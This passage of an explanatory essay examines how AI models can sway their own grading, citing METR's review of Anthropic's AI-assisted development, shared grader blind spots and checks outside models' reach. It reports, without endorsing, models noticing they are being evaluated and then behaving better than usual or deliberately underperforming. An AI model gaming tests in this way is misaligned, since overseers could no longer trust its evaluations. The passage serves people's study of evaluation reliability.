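A model can also influence feedback by helping to build the next model. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers this figure very uncertain.

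For now, the models mostly assist human researchers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. At Google, the Argon report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though models had automated some parts of it.

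A model that helps write its successor's grader is influencing the successor's reward, not its own. A lenient grader doesn't reinforce anything in the earlier model unless that model is still training. The greater risk is that the two models share blind spots, so the grader could miss mistakes that the successor tends to make. Zhou found that wrong answers shaped by one model's verdicts also fooled models from other companies. A person would have to catch the mistakes the grader missed, and Anthropic's review showed that people miss some too.

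Several kinds of test remain largely outside the models' influence:

- *Proof checkers and program runs.* The policy must have no access to the checking software, and someone has to make sure that the statement or test case is the right one.
- *Questions and answers kept by outsiders.* A model can't prepare for a specific question it has never seen, provided that neither the question nor the answer has leaked into its training data.
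- *Results in the physical world.* A model may design an experiment, but it doesn't decide how the chemicals react. Such results are often slow and expensive, and people or software still have to record them correctly.

Another way a model can influence its grade is by recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about their situation, such as whether they were being evaluated, as reinforcement learning progressed. A model that recognises a test can behave better than usual or deliberately do worse, which makes tests of conduct less reliable, but recognising that a hard mathematics problem is a test doesn't help the model solve it.

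METR's assessment was only partly independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but METR relied on data Anthropic supplied. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check all of METR's reasoning. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

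The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own benchmark index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that the index may exaggerate the overall improvement. The best-documented gains are therefore in work that can be checked with a program or an answer key. Gains are less certain in work such as choosing a research question, which a person or another model usually has to judge.
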